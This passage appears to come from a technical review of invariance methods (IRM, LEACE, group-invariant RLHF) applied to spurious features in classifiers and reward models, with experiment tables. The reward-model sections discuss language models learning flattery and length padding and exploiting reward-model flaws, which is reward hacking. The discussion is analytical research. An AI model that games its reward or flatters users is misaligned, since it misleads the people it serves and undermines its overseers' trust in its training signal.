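Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender more competitive as a predictor. If they did this after sampling, as their description suggests, gender matched the training label in only 74.5% and 65% of biographies, while a perfect profession classifier would match it in 75%. ERM would then rely on gender mostly because the professions are hard to tell apart using the frozen features. ERM's worse results on similar professions fit this explanation.

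In the second experiment, Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's name replaced another actor's in 5% of the training film reviews. Freeman's name appeared in positive reviews and Sandler's in negative ones, always in one domain and 85% of the time in the other. Unlike "moon" and "sun", these names may have had associations for the language network before the experiment.

The table shows how much accuracy fell when a review contained the misleading name. The overall figure covers unchanged reviews, reviews with the matching name and reviews with the misleading one.

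| Method | Overall accuracy | Fall on negative reviews | Fall on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 points | 15.1 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 points | 11.4 points |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 points | 3.1 points |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 points | −0.1 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 points | −5.1 points |

A larger penalty reduced the average fall, from 18.6 points with ERM to 4.9 with λ at 100, but it also reduced overall accuracy. The average at λ = 100 understates how much the names still affected the model, because Freeman's name still caused many errors on negative reviews while Sandler's name now made the model more accurate on positive ones. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names have unequal associations in the frozen features, so one penalty weight cannot suppress both at the same rate.

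### Alternatives for a frozen network

Grunenwald and colleagues had to know the attribute of each training example to build these domains. A developer with that information could also balance the data or use group DRO, but the study does not compare IRM with either and leaves such comparisons to future work. It also leaves open whether its results hold when the whole language network is trained.

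Balancing is a strong alternative here. In the biographies, 10.5% of the training examples go against the usual gender, so reweighting would leave an effective sample size of 38% of the original. Reweighting can fail in a large network because the network memorizes the exceptions, but a linear head on 768 features has limited capacity to do so. Deep feature reweighting, which did well on photographs, is much the same approach.

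Another option is to remove the attribute from the features after training. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a linear formula that gives the features the same mean for every value of the attribute, while changing them as little as possible in mean squared distance. This guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the new features with a lower log loss than one that ignores them. Adversarial training, as in DANN, doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the features for the pooled Coloured MNIST are a digit value (1 for high, −1 for low) and a colour value (1 for red, −1 for green), LEACE sets the colour value to zero and subtracts 0.35 times the original colour value from the digit value. The new digit value is ±0.65 when the original values match and ±1.35 when they differ, with a mean of zero for each colour. A linear head can still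 predict the digit from the sign, but a nonlinear classifier can recover the colour exactly from the four possible values. LEACE is therefore better suited to features that feed a linear head on a frozen network than to features that feed more nonlinear layers.

### Reward models

A reward model learns to score answers from human choices between them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to choose longer answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery, and the language model then learns to write longer or more flattering answers.

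For a prompt q, a preferred answer u⁺ and a rejected answer u⁻, the usual loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q, u^+) - r(q, u^-)\big)$$

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability.

IRM may not be the right tool for this problem. It keeps features that predict the label equally well in every domain, and here the label is the rater's recorded choice. If raters everywhere like flattery to the same degree, flattery is a stable predictor of their choices, and IRM's objective does not penalize the model for using it. IRM can help only with the part of the correlation that varies between domains, for instance if some groups of raters favour long answers more than others do. To remove a stable preference, the developer needs other information, such as pairs of answers that differ in flattery but not in content.

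Counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues defined, is closer to what a developer wants. It would require a reward model to give an answer the same score when only its length or tone changes. Length is a difficult case because making an answer longer often adds useful content. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which proposes causal rewards for training language models, cites Veitch and colleagues' work alongside studies of length bias, flattery and discrimination.

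*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's features into a causal and a non-causal part. It reports that its rewards were substantially less sensitive to length and flattery than those of strong baselines. To test sensitivity to length, it grouped answers to math problems by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups.

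A low value on that measure is not always good. If longer solutions are correct more often, an accurate reward model should give them higher scores on average. The measure also falls if a model compresses all its scores, so a fair comparison needs rewards on the same scale. A better test would compare the scores of long and short solutions that are equally correct.

### Invariance in the language model's training

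In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) apply invariance at a later stage of RLHF. They change how the language model learns from the reward model, but leave the reward model itself as it is. They worry that the usual training concentrates on prompts where high rewards are easy to obtain and neglects harder ones.

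Their method divides the training examples into two groups and penalizes the difference in average return, the total reward that the language model collects:

$$\max_\theta\ \text{average return} - \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2)$$

Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, and R₁ and R₂ are the average returns of the two groups. The penalty resembles that of V-REx, with returns in place of losses. The method needs no group labels. As in EIIL, a classifier divides the examples to make the penalty as large as possible, but here the division changes throughout training. The method also adjusts a standard penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. This second penalty is stronger on the easy group and weaker on the hard one.

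Zheng and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using about 161,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and a separate set of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared it with the model before RLHF, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm) with and without the standard penalty, and DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The table gives the share of human comparisons that the new method won and lost; the rest were ties.

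| Opponent | Harmful prompts: won, lost | Ordinary prompts: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 57.4%, 17.3% | 38.5%, 12.1% | 74.3%, 14.3% |
| PPO, no penalty | 65.8%, 8.4% | 38.0%, 9.5% | 44.2%, 30.8% |
| PPO with penalty | 38.7%, 25.8% | 28.5%, 10.8% | 37.1%, 20.2% |
| DPO | 30.5%, 26.5% | 30.3%, 13.2% | 32.1%, 22.3% |

PPO with the penalty is the fairest baseline for judging what the groups add, because PPO without it became unstable on the chatbot data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method's win rate against this baseline exceeded its loss rate by 15, 23 and 16 percentage points on the three tasks. Without the group penalty, these margins fell to 1, 4 and 5 points, so the groups seem to account for most of the improvement. The method also did well on prompts and news articles from other datasets, losing 12.8% of comparisons with PPO without the penalty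 on news summaries, compared with 32.2% on Reddit posts.

These results do not show that the language model stopped exploiting flaws in the reward model. If the reward model adds a bonus for length, the language model could lengthen its answers equally in both groups, which would raise both returns without changing the difference between them. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to disregard length but did not measure whether the answers became longer or more flattering.

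The penalty also compares average returns between groups of prompts, which the reward model's loss does not determine. The loss uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores leaves it unchanged. One group of prompts can therefore have a higher average return than another because of an arbitrary offset, even if its answers are no better. Equal returns need not mean equal quality, though equalizing them may still help the language model learn from difficult prompts.

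### Information sources as domains

Lopez-Paz proposes using invariance across sources of information to judge whether a statement is true, and expresses this idea with IRM's objective, treating each source as a training domain. A language model trained on enough repetitions of "the capital of France is Berlin" will assign it a high probability, even if all the repetitions come from one source. People would check the claim in newspapers, encyclopedias and conversations with teachers, and reject it if those sources contradicted it.

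The essay contains no experiments, so the proposal is untested, and it would face some of the same difficulties as other uses of IRM. A classifier could escape IRM's constraint by recognizing each source's style, just as it could by recognizing a hospital's metal token. Sources also copy from one another, and a false claim that appeared in all of them would look invariant.

The essay also sketches a version that needs no new training. The language model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each of them, and then extracts what the answers have in common. For a question about a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of three medical specialists. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Lopez-Paz thinks this might work better than IRM did because written reasoning, unlike a bare label, can reveal that a model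 identified a waterbird from the water behind it. This depends on the written reasoning being faithful. He acknowledges that several answers from one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal the effects of a question's phrasing, but detecting an error that runs through all the training data would take other models, retrieved documents or experiments.
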